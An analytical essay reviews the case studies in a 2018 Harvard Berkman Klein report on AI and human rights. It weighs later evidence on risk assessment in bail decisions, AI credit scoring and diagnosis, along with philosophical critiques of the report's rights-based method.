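# The Six Case Studies in Hannah Hilligoss and Colleagues' 2018 Report on AI and Human Rights

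## The report, its method and its reception

International law recognizes that every person has rights, including the rights to privacy, a fair trial, education and free expression. Courts, banks, hospitals and employers have begun to hand some decisions that affect these rights to artificial intelligence (AI). *Artificial Intelligence & Human Rights* (Raso, Hilligoss and colleagues, 2018) examines how this change affects people's rights in six uses of AI: predicting whether a defendant will reoffend, scoring borrowers, diagnosing disease, policing online content, hiring, and grading essays. Harvard University's Berkman Klein Center for Internet & Society published the report on September 25, 2018.

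The report has five authors. Filippo Raso, a new graduate of Harvard Law School, is listed first, and Hannah Hilligoss, then a program coordinator at the center, is second. The others are Vivek Krishnamurthy, a lawyer affiliated with the center; Christopher Bavitz, a clinical professor of law and the senior author; and Levin Kim, who led the work on the charts. None of them signed individual chapters, so the findings belong to all five.

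The Canadian government sponsored the project, though the report states that the views are the authors' alone. According to Harvard Law School, part of the money came from the Digital Inclusion Lab at Global Affairs Canada, the country's foreign ministry. The report names a draft strategy paper by the same lab as one of two significant early documents on AI and human rights. The sponsor therefore had a stake in the approach, though this doesn't show that it steered the findings. The project was also part of the Ethics and Governance of AI Initiative, which the center ran with the MIT Media Lab. Donors had raised $26 million for the initiative by 2017, according to Etulain, Barry and Horváth, who evaluated it for its funders.

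Explaining the project's appeal, Hilligoss told Harvard Law Today, the law school's news site, that bringing AI into an existing system is "a unique opportunity to reassess the values we are institutionalizing." This raises two questions. If people can use AI to make a system fairer, or to strengthen a right for more people, should they, and does existing law let them? Answering either question requires first examining the old system closely, which is where the report's method starts.

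### The legal yardstick

Hilligoss and colleagues treat human rights as law and leave moral philosophy aside. Their main list of rights is the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which the UN General Assembly adopted in 1948. The declaration is a resolution and does not bind states by itself, although Canada and many other countries hold that UN members must observe it because they accepted the UN Charter. Two 1966 treaties make much of it binding on states that ratify them. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights covers matters such as fair trials and free expression, and its duties apply at once. The International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights covers matters such as health and work, and states need only realize those rights gradually, as their resources allow.

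All of this is addressed mainly to governments, but companies build most AI. For companies, the report applies the 2011 UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which are not law either. Under them, a business should avoid causing or contributing to harm, help put right the harm it does cause, and carry out human rights due diligence, which means continually working to identify, prevent and reduce its harm to rights.

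### Baseline first, then AI

The first step is to establish the baseline, meaning the good and bad effects a field already had on rights before anyone introduced AI. For example, no criminal justice system respects defendants' rights perfectly, and a critic who forgets this will blame software for harm that police and judges were already doing. The baseline includes the field's remedies, such as regulators and appeals, and how well they work.

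The second step is to identify what AI changes. If a field's effect on people's rights is better with AI than it was without, the authors count AI's effect as positive, even if the field still does harm. Suppose, for illustration, that lenders used to turn away 20 of every 100 reliable borrowers and now turn away 15. The authors would count that change as positive, although 15 reliable borrowers are still turned away. They also ask whether existing remedies still work once AI is introduced. An American can demand that a credit agency correct an error in a credit report. But in 2018, they write, no US law gave that person any recourse when a lender's algorithm used thousands of variables and some of the data were wrong.

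This is a sensible way to compare, and it guards against both too much enthusiasm and too much pessimism about AI. But the answer depends on what counts as "before AI", and the report is inconsistent about this. Its definition of AI covers older expert systems, which apply rules that people wrote down, as well as newer systems that learn from data. Yet its explanation of the baseline gives a rule-based diagnostic program as an example of what came before AI. The dividing line also varies between cases, with conventional credit scores counted as "before AI" and medical expert systems dating from the 1970s counted as AI. The choice of baseline matters because a new risk assessment tool (a system that scores how likely a defendant or offender is to reoffend) might look like progress compared with a judge's unaided hunch but like very little progress compared with the questionnaire the court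 already used.

Once the authors have a change in view, they trace it to at least one of three sources:

- **Training data.** A system that learns from biased records will reproduce the bias, and may make it worse.
- **System design.** People decide what the system should optimize and which variables it may consider, and they bring their own experience and prejudices to those decisions.
- **Complex interactions.** A system in use meets people and institutions, and the results may be ones that nobody foresaw.

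A company can examine a system's data and design before releasing it. The system's interactions are harder to examine, since some of their effects may go undetected even after it is running. One example is the chilling effect, in which people hold back from speaking or associating for fear of the consequences. A lender could audit all its records and code without learning that a customer had avoided a meeting to protect a credit score.

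The authors don't use the three sources as a checklist in the case studies. The credit case comes closest, with a passage on data quality followed by one on programmers' choices. In the other cases, readers mostly have to work out for themselves which source applies.

### The six cases

The authors chose their six fields because together they show AI's benefits and dangers across many rights, and because organizations were already using AI to make decisions in all of them. This kept the analysis from being speculative. They left out self-driving cars and autonomous weapons, two of the most debated uses of AI. They said other researchers had already studied both much more thoroughly. Autonomous weapons also fall more naturally under international humanitarian law, which governs armed conflict.

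The table sorts the rights in each case according to the report's chart captions and closing summaries. The numbers refer to articles of the Universal Declaration.

| Case | Mainly benefit | Mainly harm | Mixed or indeterminate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal risk assessment | Life, liberty and security (3) | Freedom from arbitrary detention (9), fair hearing (10), presumption of innocence (11), privacy (12) | Non-discrimination (2), equality before the law (7) |
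| Credit scoring | Work (23), standard of living (25), education (26) | Privacy (12), expression (19), assembly and association (20) | Non-discrimination (2), equality before the law (7) |
| Medical diagnosis | Life, liberty and security (3), work (23), standard of living (25), education (26) | Privacy (12) | None |
| Content moderation | Life, liberty and security (3), moderators' working conditions (23) | Privacy (12), expression (19) | Non-discrimination (2) |
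| Hiring | None | Privacy (12), expression (19), assembly and association (20) | Non-discrimination (2), equal pay (23) |
| Essay scoring | Standard of living (25), education (26) | Privacy (12) | Expression (19) |

The last column mixes two different situations. In the first, which the report calls an indeterminate impact, AI may help or harm a right and the evidence doesn't settle which. Content moderation fits this description, because a system might copy reviewers' prejudices or might learn to avoid them. In the second, AI helps some people and harms others. The report expects this in credit scoring: some members of marginalized groups will get loans that they could not get before, and others will lose out because of whom they know. Krishnamurthy told Harvard Law Today that all six cases had winners and losers, often on the same right, and that this was not the expected result.

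The authors conclude that AI already affects "the full range of human rights". The table supports this for the kinds of rights affected, which are civil and political as well as economic and social. The phrase is generous about their number, because the six lists draw on 12 of the declaration's 30 articles. Two of the lists, for diagnosis and essay scoring, have no entry for discrimination.

The summary of findings departs further from the case studies. It lists equality, expression, association, assembly and work as rights that AI significantly affects, and judges the effect so far "more negative than positive". The cases support that judgement for expression and association, but not for work or equality. Of the four cases that address work, three describe a benefit and one could go either way, and the effect on equality is mixed wherever it appears. The authors' concern elsewhere about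 AI putting people out of work may explain the more negative verdict.

### Privacy, and other admitted limits

The authors judge that AI affects privacy more than any other right, and they find that it harms privacy in all six cases. Companies that build AI need a great deal of data and have an incentive to collect more in case it proves useful. Removing names offers weak protection, since an algorithm can often work out whose records they are. Stronger techniques also leave privacy at risk. The authors imagine a retailer that trains a marketing system on sales data protected by differential privacy, a mathematical method for hiding any one person's contribution to a dataset. Even after deleting the data, the retailer could use what the system learned to guess intimate facts about a customer it never identifies by name.

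Hilligoss and her colleagues deliberately give privacy little space in the case studies. They call this a pragmatic choice, meant to move the discussion of AI and human rights on to other rights. That is a reasonable division of labor, but it has a drawback in the case of medical diagnosis, where privacy is the only harm listed against several benefits. The report gives it one paragraph, on the misuse of health and genetic data, and doesn't try to weigh that risk against better diagnoses.

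The authors say they worked from published material and drew "reasonable inferences" about likely effects, at a level of detail suited to a whole sector rather than a particular product. Better evidence was frequently unavailable because companies often keep the workings of their systems secret. The authors admit that their choice of which rights to analyze was subjective. They also write that they "validated" the method, meaning that they consulted people in the technology and human rights communities. Consultation can show that a method makes sense to experts, but not that two teams using it would reach the same ratings.

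The report recommends that companies carry out due diligence before they release a system and for as long as it runs. Governments should at least ensure that they do, perhaps with incentives to open training data and outputs to outside reviewers. Grievance mechanisms, through which people can complain to a company and get redress, would address some of the harms, but they suit serious harm to a few people better than slight harm to many. In the report's example, seven lenders refuse a loan applicant and three accept. Even if some of the seven discriminated, the applicant might never suspect it, let alone prove it. Where AI helps some people at the expense of others, the report argues that governments should decide what is fair, because only democratic institutions have the legitimacy to do so.

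### Can a list of rights settle anything?

Two weeks later, Krishnamurthy, Hilligoss and Raso restated the case for a wider audience in a post, *It's not enough for AI to be "ethical"*, which the Berkman Klein Center dates to October 9, 2018. Their thesis, given in the rest of the title, was that AI must also respect rights. They gave human rights "pride of place among the navigational aids" that guide the development of AI.

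The most direct reply came from Cansu Canca, a philosopher who founded and directs the AI Ethics Lab. *AI & Global Governance* (Canca, 2019), an article for the United Nations University, treats the post and the report as examples of the fashionable idea that the Universal Declaration can replace ethics. In Canca's account, the idea appeals to people because the declaration seems to offer a clear framework that everyone accepts and that leads to binding rules, while ethics looks like a matter of taste. Canca answers that this agreement is real but shallow. Nearly everyone also agrees, in ethics, that health, justice and self-government are good, and the difficulty starts when two goods conflict and someone has to choose between them.

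Canca's test case, medical diagnosis, comes from the report itself. AI that diagnoses well serves the rights to life and to an adequate standard of living, but building it takes data that people may want to keep private. If engineers can protect privacy completely, there is no conflict, and building it is acceptable under every theory. If they can't, and patients are dying now, Canca argues that the declaration offers no way to decide, because it lists the rights on both sides. A utilitarian, who judges acts by their total good and harm, would look for the arrangement that does the least harm overall. A Kantian, who holds that one must never treat people merely as means, would ask what consent requires once names are removed from the data. Theorists of social justice would look at which parts of society gain and lose. These theories may lead to different answers, but each offers a way to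 work toward one. Canca adds that Raso and colleagues show such conflicts without resolving them.

Canca's reading does not hold up well as an account of what the authors wanted. They call for the discussion of AI ethics to "expand" to include human rights, and the title of the post includes the word "also". *Artificial Intelligence Needs Human Rights*, published two months after Canca's article, fits the criticism better, since in it Saslow and Lorenz (2019) urged policymakers to shift the debate from ethical principles to human rights. Still, Canca's impression is understandable, because Raso and colleagues describe the movement for ethical AI in their abstract and then introduce their own project with "on the other hand".

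Canca also moves too quickly from the declaration to national law, leaving out the treaties in between, which contain rules for conflicts between rights. Under Article 19 of the covenant on civil and political rights, a state may restrict expression only by law, and only where necessary for certain purposes, such as protecting the rights of others or public health. Hilligoss and colleagues cite that rule in their case study on content moderation. The declaration itself has a general clause on limits, Article 29, which allows the law to restrict one person's rights to secure respect for another's.

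But the central complaint still holds. A rule of this kind sets out what a government must show before it limits a right, but not how many earlier diagnoses would justify how much exposure of medical records, and Hilligoss and colleagues never apply such a rule in the diagnosis case. Their method ends in separate ratings with no way to combine them, so someone who finishes the case knows which rights are at stake but is no closer to knowing whether to build the system. Their answer to conflicts is to refer them to democratic governments, which settles who should decide, but members of a parliament will still need reasons for voting one way or the other. Canca's philosophers don't produce a number either. Somebody would first have to choose between the utilitarian and the Kantian, and Canca grants that utilitarians would argue about exactly where to draw the line.

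Mantelero and Esposito (2021), in *An evidence-based methodology for human rights impact assessment*, take a position between the two that seems about right. They call Canca's view "ethics after", because it applies ethics once rights conflict, and they find it only partially correct. Rights do grow out of ethical values, but legislators and judges have since made them much more definite. A company that starts again from general ethical values discards that work and can be conveniently vague about its legal duties. Mantelero and Esposito still use ethics to choose among options that all respect human rights, such as how much data a city should collect about its residents when every version of the plan is lawful.

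Other critics point to harms that a list of rights leaves out. Stephen Downes, in a short note on Canca's article, observes that lying is wrong even though nobody has a right to be told the truth. The Global Solutions Initiative's *Artificial Intelligence Needs an Ethics Framework* similarly argues that AI could make wealth and power more unequal without violating any specific right. Raso and colleagues anticipated this difficulty. They concede that a company whose product displaces many workers can't easily tell what, if anything, the right to work requires of it.

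### What later writers took from it

By July 2026, readers had downloaded the report 20,213 times from SSRN, an online repository of research papers. Scholars have mostly cited it for its overview. *A Human Rights-Based Approach to Responsible AI* (2022) cites it for the use of human rights as a legal framework for identifying harm, then argues that human rights should also supply the values that developers build into AI.

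Mantelero and Esposito are more critical. They place the report among documents that list the rights AI might affect but offer no working model for assessing the effect. This is a little harsh, since Hilligoss and colleagues do have a method and insist on a baseline, which goes beyond listing rights. But they provide no scale for how likely or serious a harm is, so the criticism is fair on that point. Mantelero and Esposito built their own model from more than 700 decisions and documents of data protection authorities in six countries, and tried it on a smart device and a plan for a smart city in Canada.

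Two weeks after the report came out, Latonero (2018), who had advised on its method, made a similar case for human rights as a guide to AI in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*. Chatham House, the British policy institute, later judged that people working on AI governance had, with some exceptions, overlooked human rights. The human rights organization ICAAD (2025) and the law firm King & Wood Mallesons found that most catalogs of AI harms still made no explicit link to human rights, and proposed a framework that matches ten rights with particular harms.

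Few of these writers discuss the individual cases. Canca, the main exception, takes the ratings for medical diagnosis as given and argues only about what follows from them.

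## Criminal justice and credit: evidence from court records and lenders' figures

Courts and lenders were using statistics to predict people's behavior long before machine learning. According to Hilligoss and colleagues, statisticians began looking in the 1920s for signs that a parolee would reoffend, and the first credit scores appeared around the 1970s. Newer systems in both fields should therefore be compared with older scores as well as with human judgment. The evidence is much better for the courts, where outside researchers could work from records and later run experiments. On lending, the report relies heavily on what two companies said about their own products.

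### Risk scores before machine learning

The early statisticians wanted to stop courts from locking people up needlessly and to limit the effect of officials' prejudices. They compared people who reoffended with people who didn't, and built scoring tools from the differences. Later tools also included factors that can change, such as a person's skills or psychological profile.

These tools relied on staff to judge such things as whether someone was behaving antisocially, and two staff members could score the same person differently. Police also targeted minority communities disproportionately, which distorted the records. Courts gave long sentences to the people they considered most dangerous, who then had no chance to reoffend, so no one could tell from the data whether the courts were right. In *Ewert v. Canada* (2018), the Supreme Court of Canada noted that a tool built and checked on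 the majority population may not work for minorities. A prisoner with a misleading score could lose access to cultural programs or a chance at parole.

Hilligoss and her colleagues couldn't tell whether the older tools had helped or hurt defendants' liberty. But they concluded that the tools harmed the right to a fair trial, because courts lacked the means to examine them and the scores looked more objective than they were.

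### The New York simulation

The newest tools take data straight from government databases, which makes the scoring consistent, and some use machine learning to adjust the weight of each factor as results come in. The report's best evidence that this helps is a 2017 study by Jon Kleinberg and colleagues, who simulated bail decisions in New York City. In the report's summary, an algorithm could have cut the number of people in jail before trial by 40% with no increase in crime. Alternatively, the city could have jailed just as many people, but different ones, and had 25% less crime. Either way, its jails would have held significantly fewer Black and Hispanic people. (The report writes of the city's "crime rate", but a bail decision can only affect offenses by people awaiting trial.)

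These numbers are large for a change that costs a court so little. But they are subject to a problem that Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, describe as "selective labels", in which the judge's decision determines which outcomes can be observed. Court records show what defendants did after a judge released them, but not what the other defendants would have done if released.

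A judge might jail a defendant after hearing threats against a witness, even though the paperwork resembles that of 100 released defendants, ten of whom reoffended. An algorithm that uses only the paperwork would estimate this defendant's risk at 10% too, and a simulation that relies on this estimate would count the release as fairly safe. Kleinberg's group could partly correct for this problem because cases are assigned to judges largely by chance, and some judges release more people than others. The group could therefore use the behavior of defendants released by lenient judges to estimate what similar defendants jailed by strict judges would have done. This method provides no evidence about people whom even the most lenient judge would jail.

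A simulation also can't tell whether judges would follow the algorithm's advice.

### COMPAS and the arithmetic of fairness

ProPublica, a US news organization, provided the opposing evidence in a 2016 analysis of COMPAS, a commercial risk assessment tool that some US courts use for bail and sentencing. Among people who did not reoffend, COMPAS had rated 45% of Black defendants high risk, compared with 23% of white defendants. Yet its accuracy was similar for the two groups, at 63% for Black defendants and 59% for white defendants.

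Anthony Flores, Kristin Bechtel and Christopher Lowenkamp replied that year in *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*. Hilligoss and colleagues say only that it raises questions about ProPublica's accuracy and method. They think a different 2016 paper matters more. In it, Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan argued that a risk score generally can't be fair in every sense at once.

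A made-up example shows why. A tool catches 60% of the people who will reoffend, and 60% of the people it flags do reoffend. It assesses two groups of 100 people that differ only in how many reoffend.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People who reoffend | 50 | 30 |
| Reoffenders flagged (60%) | 30 | 18 |
| Everyone flagged (60% of them correctly) | 50 | 30 |
| People wrongly flagged | 20 | 12 |
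| People who don't reoffend | 50 | 70 |
| False positive rate | 20 ÷ 50 = 40% | 12 ÷ 70 = 17% |

The tool is equally good at catching reoffenders in both groups, and a flag means the same thing in both. Still, a harmless member of Group A is more than twice as likely to get a false flag. In general, if a share *p* of a group reoffends, the tool catches a share *c* of those people, and a share *r* of its flags are right, then:

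false positive rate = *p* ÷ (1 − *p*) × *c* × (1 − *r*) ÷ *r*

If *c* and *r* are fixed, the false positive rate must rise with *p*. To give both groups the same rate, the designer must let *c* or *r* differ between them, for example by catching a smaller share of Group A's reoffenders or letting a flag be more reliable in one group than in the other. The conflict disappears only if the groups reoffend at the same rate or the tool never flags anyone wrongly.

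So a defender and a critic of COMPAS can both have their numbers right, but that doesn't mean the tool is fine. Researchers can't observe reoffending directly, so they usually count arrests. If police arrest Black people more often for the same conduct, some of the difference in *p* comes from policing. Hilligoss and colleagues also argue that heavy policing of minorities skews training data, which leads an algorithm to put too much weight on variables that stand in for race.

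Krishnamurthy told Harvard Law School that it was unclear whether to blame an AI system for racist sentences or "hundreds of years of human judges who have been discriminating". The question of blame is fair, but a defendant has more reason to care whether a judge makes better decisions with the score than without it.

### What judges did with a score

In 2018 nobody had published a randomized test of this, but one was already running in Dane County, Wisconsin. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) reports on this trial of the Public Safety Assessment, a tool that uses a person's age and criminal history to score the risks of missing court, committing a new offense and committing a new violent offense. Court staff calculated the scores for every case but gave them to the judge, with a recommendation, only when the case number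 was even.

The risk score made very little difference to the judge's decisions. In the first 1,891 cases, the judge released about 75% of people without cash bail when there was no score and 74% when there was one. Racial differences barely changed either. There were hints that the score made the judge more lenient with women and stricter with high-risk men, which would have widened an existing gap between the sexes.

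Ben-Michael and colleagues then used the experiment to account for the missing outcomes. Because case numbers are effectively random, the cases with and without a score should include the same share of people who would stay out of trouble if released without cash bail. They could count how many of those people the judge released without cash bail. If the judge released more of them when there was a score, the judge must have imposed bail on fewer. They found that the score did not reduce the judge's error rate. Following the tool's recommendations automatically would have done worse than the judge, largely because it would have imposed cash bail on more people who didn't need it.

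This is disappointing next to the New York simulation, although the two are not quite comparable. The Public Safety Assessment adds up nine factors with fixed weights and is much simpler than the algorithm in the simulation.

A larger trial in Utah gives a different picture. Imai, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *Triage Score*, report on 9,855 first arrests in four counties, where judges made their first decision from files without a hearing. Adding up the published shares, judges released 18.3% of people without cash bail when they had no score and 23.6% when they had one. With roughly 5,000 cases on each side, chance is an unlikely explanation. The same figures imply that police rearrested about 16% of the first group and 17% of the second within two years, a gap that chance could easily produce. (Release here means only that the judge didn't require cash bail. Some of these people stayed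 in jail for other reasons, such as an immigration case.)

The contrast is most likely due to how strict the judges already were. The Wisconsin judge was already releasing three-quarters of defendants without cash bail, and the tool's advice tended to be harsher than the judge's own decisions. Utah's judges were much harsher than the tool. Even when they saw a score, they required cash bail against its recommendation in 46% of all cases. Such a tool can apparently make a strict court more lenient but have almost no effect on a lenient one, so a single rating for "AI risk assessment" hides important differences between courts.

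The Utah paper also questions what risk scores are for. A score predicts what a defendant will do if released without bail, but not whether bail would change that. Bail might prevent one person's next offense, make no difference to another's, and make a third person more likely to offend, yet all three could have the same score.

### The verdicts on criminal justice

Hilligoss and colleagues expect low-risk people to gain liberty through more pretrial releases and shorter sentences, and the public to become somewhat safer. They expect this only if the tools are more accurate than humans, and they concede in a footnote that other researchers had questioned that. The Utah result supports the prediction about release, but the Wisconsin result doesn't, and neither trial dealt with sentencing.

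Hilligoss and colleagues say the effect on equality is unclear, because biased data could worsen inequality while the New York simulation suggests it could be reduced. That conclusion was right in 2018, and the Wisconsin trial gives no reason to change it.

The report's firmest negative verdict concerns the rights to a fair hearing and to mount a defense. Companies treat their formulas and training data as trade secrets, and machine learning can produce scores that nobody can explain or reproduce, so defendants can hardly challenge them. Hilligoss and her colleagues hoped that courts would be better at policing AI in their own field than elsewhere, because the law spells out defendants' rights in detail. But they acknowledged the case of Eric Loomis, in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed a judge to consider a COMPAS score at sentencing although its formula was secret. Critics attacked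 the US Supreme Court for declining to review that decision.

The danger is real, but it depends on the product. The Public Safety Assessment's factors are public, and its printout lists the events in a person's record that led to the score. Hilligoss and colleagues had already found that courts couldn't properly review the older tools, so by their own method they should attribute to AI only the harm it adds, but they never say how much that is. The same problem affects their claim about arbitrary detention, which they expect when a complex algorithm wrongly labels someone high risk, because the old questionnaires also wrongly labeled people high risk.

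### Borrowers without a history

Before credit scores, lenders relied on personal impressions and community references, which made it easy for prejudice to affect their decisions. Scores reduced this problem but did not eliminate it. FICO scores, which 90% of US lenders used in 2018, were based on factors such as payment history, debts and recent applications for credit. This method works badly for thin-file borrowers, who have too little credit history for a reliable conventional score. They tend to be young adults, immigrants, members of minorities or recently divorced women, and many would repay a loan as reliably as anyone else.

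The data in credit files was also lopsided. FICO considered mortgage and credit card payments but not rent, so paying the rent on time for ten years did not improve a person's score, and minority families in the United States are more likely to rent. Businesses also had more reason to report a missed payment than a routine one. The damage went beyond loans, because employers, landlords and insurers also checked credit scores.

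AI lenders offered a way to assess thin-file borrowers, who have little credit history, by treating "all data as credit data". ZestFinance, a US company, considered more than 3,000 variables, including whether applicants typed in capital letters. Lenddo looked at social media, location, browsing, purchases, and call and text logs. In countries where almost everyone is a thin-file borrower, phone data may be a person's only financial record.

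ZestFinance claimed a default rate less than half the industry average, and Lenddo claimed that it raised approvals by 15% and cut defaults by 12%. Hilligoss and colleagues call these "early results" and add that the benefits would be very significant if the figures were accurate and applied more widely. A lender can cut defaults just by turning more people away, so ZestFinance's figure alone doesn't show whether access to credit improved. Lenddo's figures are more informative because they cover both approvals and defaults, but they come from the company's own fact sheet. Neither company's figures show who got the loans or on what terms. The newspaper article behind the ZestFinance claim describes the company's loans as small and high-rate, and such a loan could leave a borrower worse off.

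Hilligoss and her colleagues nevertheless count AI lending as a benefit for work, education and the standard of living, because low-risk borrowers will get more credit and can use it to study or start a business. This is plausible, but they offer company figures for the increase in credit and no evidence that borrowers use it in these ways. Raso, who had known little about the limits of conventional credit scores, told Harvard Law School that the finding on access was "pleasantly surprising".

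Later counts confirm that the thin-file problem was large. The report cites a 2015 study by the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a US regulator, but doesn't print the study's total. That study put the number of American adults with no credit record in 2010 at 25.9 million. Kambara and Luce (2025), in *Technical correction and update to the CFPB's credit invisibles estimate*, cut this to 13.5 million, mainly because the original data had left out people whose files held only things like closed accounts or deferred student loans. Most of these people moved into the group whose records were too sparse or too old to score. That group grew from 17.2 million to 29.7 million, so the total without a score stayed at about 43 million.

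By 2020 that total had fallen to about 32 million. The Federal Reserve's *Consumer & Community Context* (2025) still lists these people among those most likely to benefit from alternative data. The count does not show that AI lenders caused the fall.

### Judged by the company you keep

The same data that help a borrower with little credit history can also count against one. Hilligoss and colleagues worry most about network discrimination, in which a lender judges people by their associates. If two applicants have identical finances, an algorithm may still rate the one with friends in rich neighborhoods a better risk than the one with friends in poor neighborhoods. Where people's friends are mostly of their own race, lending will also divide by race, even if the lender never records anyone's race. This danger is one reason for the report's mixed rating on equality.

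Hilligoss and colleagues' real example is from 2009, when American Express cut the credit limit of a Black businessman. The company explained that other customers who shopped at the same places had poor repayment records. Another US lender lowered limits for people who had spent money on marriage counselors, pawn shops or pool halls, among other things.

From this, Hilligoss and colleagues predict a chilling effect on expression and association. Their examples show that lenders have punished harmless behavior, but not that any customer changed that behavior, as the prediction requires. The examples also date from 2009, while the report dates AI lending to "recent years", so by the report's own method they arguably belong to the baseline. The worry is still reasonable, because a lender that tracks phones and social media can penalize far more of a person's behavior than one that sees only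 card purchases.

### Proving discrimination

In the report's example, seven lenders refuse an applicant and three accept. The applicant would need more than a suspicion to bring a legal claim. They would need to know what proof the law requires, pay an expert to examine an algorithm that trade secret law protects, and decide whether the likely compensation is worth the expense. Most people would take one of the three offers instead.

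European law has since made part of this easier. A mobile phone operator in Austria refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month after an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled in *Automated credit assessment* (2025) that such a customer is entitled to learn which personal data went into the decision and how the company used them. Handing over the algorithm is not enough. A useful explanation might tell the customer how much the result would have changed with different data. If the company claims that the information contains trade secrets, it must show the material to a court or regulator, which decides how much the customer may see.

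This addresses the report's complaint about secrecy better than anything available in 2018, when Hilligoss and her colleagues thought it was too soon to judge Europe's rules on explanation. But an explanation covers only one person's file. To show discrimination, the applicant would usually also need to know how the lender treated other people.

US law has moved the other way. For decades, federal rules recognized discrimination by "disparate impact". Casey (2026), in *Fair housing groups file lawsuit arguing a federal rule change removes protections*, describes this as policies that look neutral but tend to harm certain groups disproportionately. A borrower could challenge such a policy without proving that the lender meant to discriminate. This standard suits network discrimination well, because an algorithm may mark people down for their friends' addresses without anyone intending to discriminate.

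In April 2026 the CFPB removed disparate impact from its rules under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, effective July 21, arguing that the act forbids only intentional discrimination. The bureau expects lower costs for lenders and perhaps lower prices for some borrowers, but admits that others may face "greater barriers to credit", according to *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* (GAO, 2026), a Government Accountability Office review for Congress. In August the Federal Trade Commission also stopped enforcing disparate-impact claims, as Berry (2026) reported in *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact*.

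Fair housing groups sued over the CFPB's rule in May, and the National Urban League and a Massachusetts community development association followed in October, according to Rouzer's *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (2026). The plaintiffs in the May case didn't ask the court to suspend the rule in the meantime, and written arguments will continue until January 2027. According to Consumer Finance Monitor (2026), a law firm's blog, the dispute will probably reach the Supreme Court, and the bureau may well win. For now, Americans who suspect a lender's algorithm of discrimination can no longer rely on the federal rule that let them bring a claim without proving intent.

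## Medical diagnosis and essay scoring: evidence from machines tested against experts

Raso and colleagues are most hopeful about AI in medical diagnosis and essay grading. In both fields, a researcher can give a machine and a human expert the same photograph or essay and compare their answers. Bail and lending don't allow such a direct test because nobody finds out how a jailed defendant or rejected borrower would have behaved.

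A machine that beats an expert has given better answers on one set of cases. That matters for a patient's right to health, but so does whether the local clinic has the machine, whether it works on similar patients, and whether anyone can treat what it finds. The gap between test results and what people need is wider in education, because a machine could copy a teacher's marks perfectly without helping students learn to write.

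### Misdiagnosis before AI

Doctors mostly diagnose by comparing symptoms and test results with patterns they have learned. According to the report, they misdiagnose 5% of US patients every year, and misdiagnosis causes 10% of patient deaths. The 5% comes from a study of adult outpatients. The report attributes the 10% to a different study, but its footnote cites the same one. Diagnosis is also getting harder, because each new test has its own error rate and a general practitioner has to know which one to order.

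Johnson's *AI can excel at medical diagnosis* describes AAPhelp, a program that a British team built in 1972 to find the causes of abdominal pain. By 1974 it was more accurate than junior doctors and almost as accurate as the most senior consultants. Forty years later it was still not in routine use.

### Skin, leukemia and eyes

The report's main figure is that an AI system correctly detected cancerous skin lesions 72% of the time, compared with 66% for dermatologists. The report took this from a magazine article. In the original study, *Dermatologist–level classification of skin cancer with deep neural networks*, Esteva, Kuprel and colleagues (2017) had a program sort images into benign growths, malignant growths and conditions that are not growths. The program's accuracy averaged 72.1% across the three categories, which is not a cancer detection rate, and the two dermatologists it was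 compared with scored 65.6% and 66.0%. Esteva and colleagues called the measure "inconclusive" because many of the "correct" answers were other dermatologists' opinions.

The same paper contains a much better test. It used only images of lesions that had been diagnosed by biopsy, and at least 21 dermatologists said whether they would biopsy or treat the lesion or reassure the patient. The program did better than most of them, so the report's conclusion was sounder than the number it chose to cite. But the dermatologists saw only a picture, and in one of the tests almost half the pictures showed cancer, a far higher share than a clinic would normally see. The team also didn't release its data, which made the result impossible to reproduce, according to *Enhanced classifier training to improve precision of a convolutional neural network*.

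The report next gives what it calls an anecdote. IBM's Watson system took ten minutes to identify a rare leukemia that had stumped a patient's doctors in Tokyo for months. This one success doesn't show how often Watson was wrong. The report says Watson searched 20 million "oncology records" held by the University of Tokyo, but Monegain's *IBM Watson pinpoints rare form of leukemia after doctors misdiagnosed patient* describes them as research papers, and Johnson describes them as clinical studies. The difference matters for an analysis of rights, because searching published papers threatens privacy much less than searching 20 million patients' files.

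The third example, IDx-DR, has the best evidence. It examines photographs of the eye for diabetic retinopathy, retinal damage that can blind people with diabetes. The US Food and Drug Administration approved it in April 2018 for use without a doctor interpreting the images. *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) reports a test in ten ordinary primary care offices, where existing staff took the photographs after four hours of training. Some of the researchers were affiliated with IDx, the company that developed the system, but an independent center with better cameras supplied the diagnoses used to check its results.

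Of 198 people with the disease, the system caught 173. Of 621 without it, the system cleared 556 and wrongly flagged 65. Earlier studies using the same standard had found that eye doctors who examined patients by hand caught between 33% and 73% of cases.

### From a correct answer to a right

From results like these, Raso and colleagues conclude that AI diagnosis is "very likely" to benefit the right to health, along with four other rights. Article 25 of the Universal Declaration links medical care to an adequate standard of living. Healthier people can work and go to school, so the rights to work and education also benefit. Raso and colleagues include the right to life because the Supreme Court of Canada ruled in 2005 that inadequate access to care can violate it.

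The first step of the argument, that machines are accurate, has support for particular tasks, but the later steps have less evidence. The report also overstates the first step. Its summary says AI systems "appear to meet or exceed" human experts, but its discussion says that few of these systems were in use and that doctors still outperformed AI at many tasks, including general diagnosis.

The second step is that more people will get a diagnosis. This was a reasonable guess in 2018, and it has held up for eye disease. Abràmoff and colleagues report that fewer than half of people with diabetes had the recommended eye exams. *Active Learning Under Expert-Budget Constraints* describes a later randomized trial in which an autonomous system raised the share of young people with diabetes who completed screening to 100%. According to *Artificial intelligence in retinal care*, IDx-DR's manufacturer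 reports that more than 1,000 clinics have the system. But the system only identifies people who should see a specialist, which doesn't solve the problem for a patient in a town without one.

After that, the report relies on assumption. It doesn't address whether health services can treat the extra patients, and it offers no evidence about how many people would return to work or school. Better health surely helps with both, but by this reasoning any effective treatment, such as a new antibiotic, would also advance the right to education.

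The report warns about the risks of collecting health data, because insurers could use genetic data to deny people coverage and police could use it too. It gives the example of Californian investigators who traced a serial killer through DNA that distant relatives had sent to a family history website. That case involved no diagnostic AI. Johnson mentions a case closer to diagnostic AI, in which a British hospital trust gave Google's DeepMind access to 1.6 million identifiable patient records.

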